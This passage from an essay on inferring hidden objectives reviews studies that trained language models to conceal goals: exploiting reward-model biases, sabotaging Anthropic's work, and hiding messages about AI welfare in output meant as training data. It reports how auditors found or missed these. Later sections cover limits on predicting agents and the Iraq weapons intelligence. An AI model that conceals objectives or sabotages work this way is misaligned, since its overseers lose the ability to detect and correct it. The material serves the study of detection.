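Audits of AI systems are a more open test, because the auditors have to come up with the aim themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the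 successes largely to samples of the training data.

This is some evidence that conversation alone can fail to reveal a hidden objective, though only one team worked without access to both the model's parameters and its training data. A follow-up study, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports tests of AI investigators on the same model. An investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The successes depended on both the data search and the internal examination.

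An audit that finds nothing is therefore only weak reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the audit detects 42 per cent of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that probability only to 6 per cent.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were familiar, such as flattering the user. Others were stranger, such as becoming increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, or hiding messages about AI welfare in the output whenever the model believed it was writing training data. Several are habits rather than objectives, but an auditor has to guess a habit in the same way as an objective. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5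 per cent of its attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. The investigator could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success.

The best tools used only inputs and outputs, which seems to contradict the earlier audit, but they did more than observe how a model treats its users. One of them made the model write the user's side of the conversation. A model trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic wrote users who said they worked there, which led the investigator to the hidden behaviour. In effect, the tool recovered a piece of the training data, and an official could hardly get anything similar from the militia.

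Sheshadri and colleagues found it easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. When a model had been trained to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, investigators read summaries that described this behaviour but reported that the model was flattering the user.

The supposed truth also needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an untrained model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing unusual in one of the other six might have been right.

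Audits are easier when the model isn't trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who read selected transcripts from an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. Officials who reduce years of patrol reports to monthly averages could similarly lose the few weeks that reveal an actor's objective.

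### Predicting what the actor will do next

An observer who doesn't know the actor's real objective can still check an inferred one by using it to predict behaviour that it wasn't inferred from. These predictions should be more accurate than those of a rule that mentions no objective. If the militia repeats the previous week's deployment nine weeks in ten, a rule that always predicts no change will be right 90 per cent of the time. Officials who only match that score by assuming that the militia maximises toll income have no evidence for their theory. To test it, they need a week for which it predicts a change in deployment.

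Such weeks usually involve something new, and then the actor's beliefs matter more. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what an observer can predict even under favourable conditions. They assumed that the observer knows the actor's objective, that the actor always does what it believes is best, and that the actor is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

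Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose objective is for as many patients as possible to recover. In its training environment, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. All of them recover on B, but only half on A. Among the other 60 per cent, a third recover on either treatment. Overall, 60 per cent of patients recover on B and 40 per cent on A, so B is the better treatment.

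Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. B worked better for patients with good blood pressure, so an observer might expect the AI to choose it. But those patients may have differed from the rest in fitness or habits. The training environment never showed how the other 60 per cent would respond if a drug improved their blood pressure, so the AI could believe either of two things about them.

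| | Recover on A | Recover on B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | B |
| With the drug, if the AI holds the first set of beliefs | 20 per cent | 80 per cent | B |
| With the drug, if it holds the second set | 80 per cent | 40 per cent | A |

Both sets of beliefs exactly fit everything that happened in training. The observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which set it holds, and so can't rule out either treatment.

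To find out whether behaviour rules out a decision, the observer can compare best and worst cases. With the drug, B will cure the 40 per cent of patients whose response is known, and anything from none to all of the other 60 per cent, so the AI could expect B to cure between 40 and 100 per cent. Similarly, it could expect A to cure between 20 and 80 per cent. The observer can rule out a decision exactly when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 establishes this for changes that fix a variable at some value, as the drug does. Here the two ranges overlap, so the observer can rule out neither decision. If 90 per cent of patients had had good blood pressure in training, and had responded in the same proportions, the ranges would have been 90 to 100 per cent for B and 45 to 55 per cent for A. The observer could then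 have been sure that the AI would choose B.

Predictions are therefore safer when the new situation resembles one that was common before. Watching the actor in more environments also narrows the ranges. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know what changed either. The observer also can't predict the AI's decisions if he doesn't know its objective and can't assume anything about how it relates to the one he has in mind.

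A failed prediction doesn't always refute the inferred objective. Suppose the officials predict that the militia will move its men to the shrine when engineers dam the river below it, but the men stay at the bridge. The militia may care little about the shrine, or it may believe the dam will keep the army away. To avoid blaming every failure on some unknown belief, the officials should write down what they think the militia believes before making the prediction, and afterwards look for separate evidence of those beliefs, such as orders to the shrine's guards.

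### Iraq's weapons, before and after the invasion

Observers of states sometimes learn years later whether their inferences were right, when a government falls and its officials and papers become available. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. That December, Iraq declared to the United Nations that it had no such weapons. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its 2004 report, which Charles Duelfer directed, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s.

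The report concluded that Saddam Hussein's main aim had been to end international sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons later, mainly because of Iran. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. If this is right, the estimate was close to the truth about his long-term aim but wrong about the weapons he had. In 1962 the analysts had also been roughly right about the Soviet aim in Cuba, but they had not expected the weapons that were there.

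Iraq's obstruction of inspectors had seemed strong evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose an analyst thought a government with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors with probability 0.9, and one without them with probability 0.1. Obstruction then multiplies the odds of hidden weapons by nine. If a government without weapons might also obstruct inspectors to keep a neighbour guessing, and this raises the second probability to 0.6, the factor is only 1.5. Iraq's denials were weak evidence in both cases, because it would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them.

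The searches produced firmer evidence of what Iraq possessed than of what Saddam wanted. The Iraq Survey Group found no written plan to restart the programmes after sanctions, and relied heavily on testimony from prisoners, who had reasons to shape their stories. In a 2020 article based partly on captured records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also questioned whether Iraq was deliberately bluffing. She attributed much of its inconsistent behaviour to disagreement over how much past cheating to admit, and to leaders' trouble controlling their subordinates. Outsiders who assumed that a dictatorship acts with a single will could easily mistake this inconsistency for concealment.

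### Reporting the result

A reader can't use "the militia probably fights for the shrine" without knowing what "probably" means. Sherman Kent described a 1951 American estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. With numerical odds, readers can see such disagreements and the authors can check their record later, though the numbers don't make an estimate more accurate.

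Suppose the officials assign the militia's possible aims the probabilities in the second column of the table below. The main alternative to protecting the shrine is independence, so they look for an offer that the militia would answer differently depending on which of the two it wants. They offer to have national police guard the shrine if the militia disbands. They estimate that the militia would accept with probability 0.6 if it wants the shrine safe and 0.05 if it wants independence or tolls. For an aim they haven't thought of, they use 0.5 because they have no better estimate.

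| Aim | Probability now | If the militia accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the shrine | 55 per cent | 88 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Independence from the capital | 30 per cent | 4 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Toll income | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 15 per cent |
| An aim not on the list | 5 per cent | 7 per cent | 4 per cent |

The officials should publish the table and the assumptions behind it before they make the offer. They assume that the militia doesn't systematically act against its own aims, that one group of leaders will decide, and that those leaders trust the police to protect the shrine. The first assumption would be hard to test with any offer. They can investigate the other two by finding out who signed the militia's last agreement and how the police have treated other shrines.

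They should also say how much the result depends on each assumption. A militia devoted to the shrine might accept with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6 if its leaders distrust the police. A refusal would then barely change the probabilities, leaving the shrine at 55 per cent and independence at 32. So the officials need to know what the leaders think of the police before treating a refusal as a sign that the militia wants independence.
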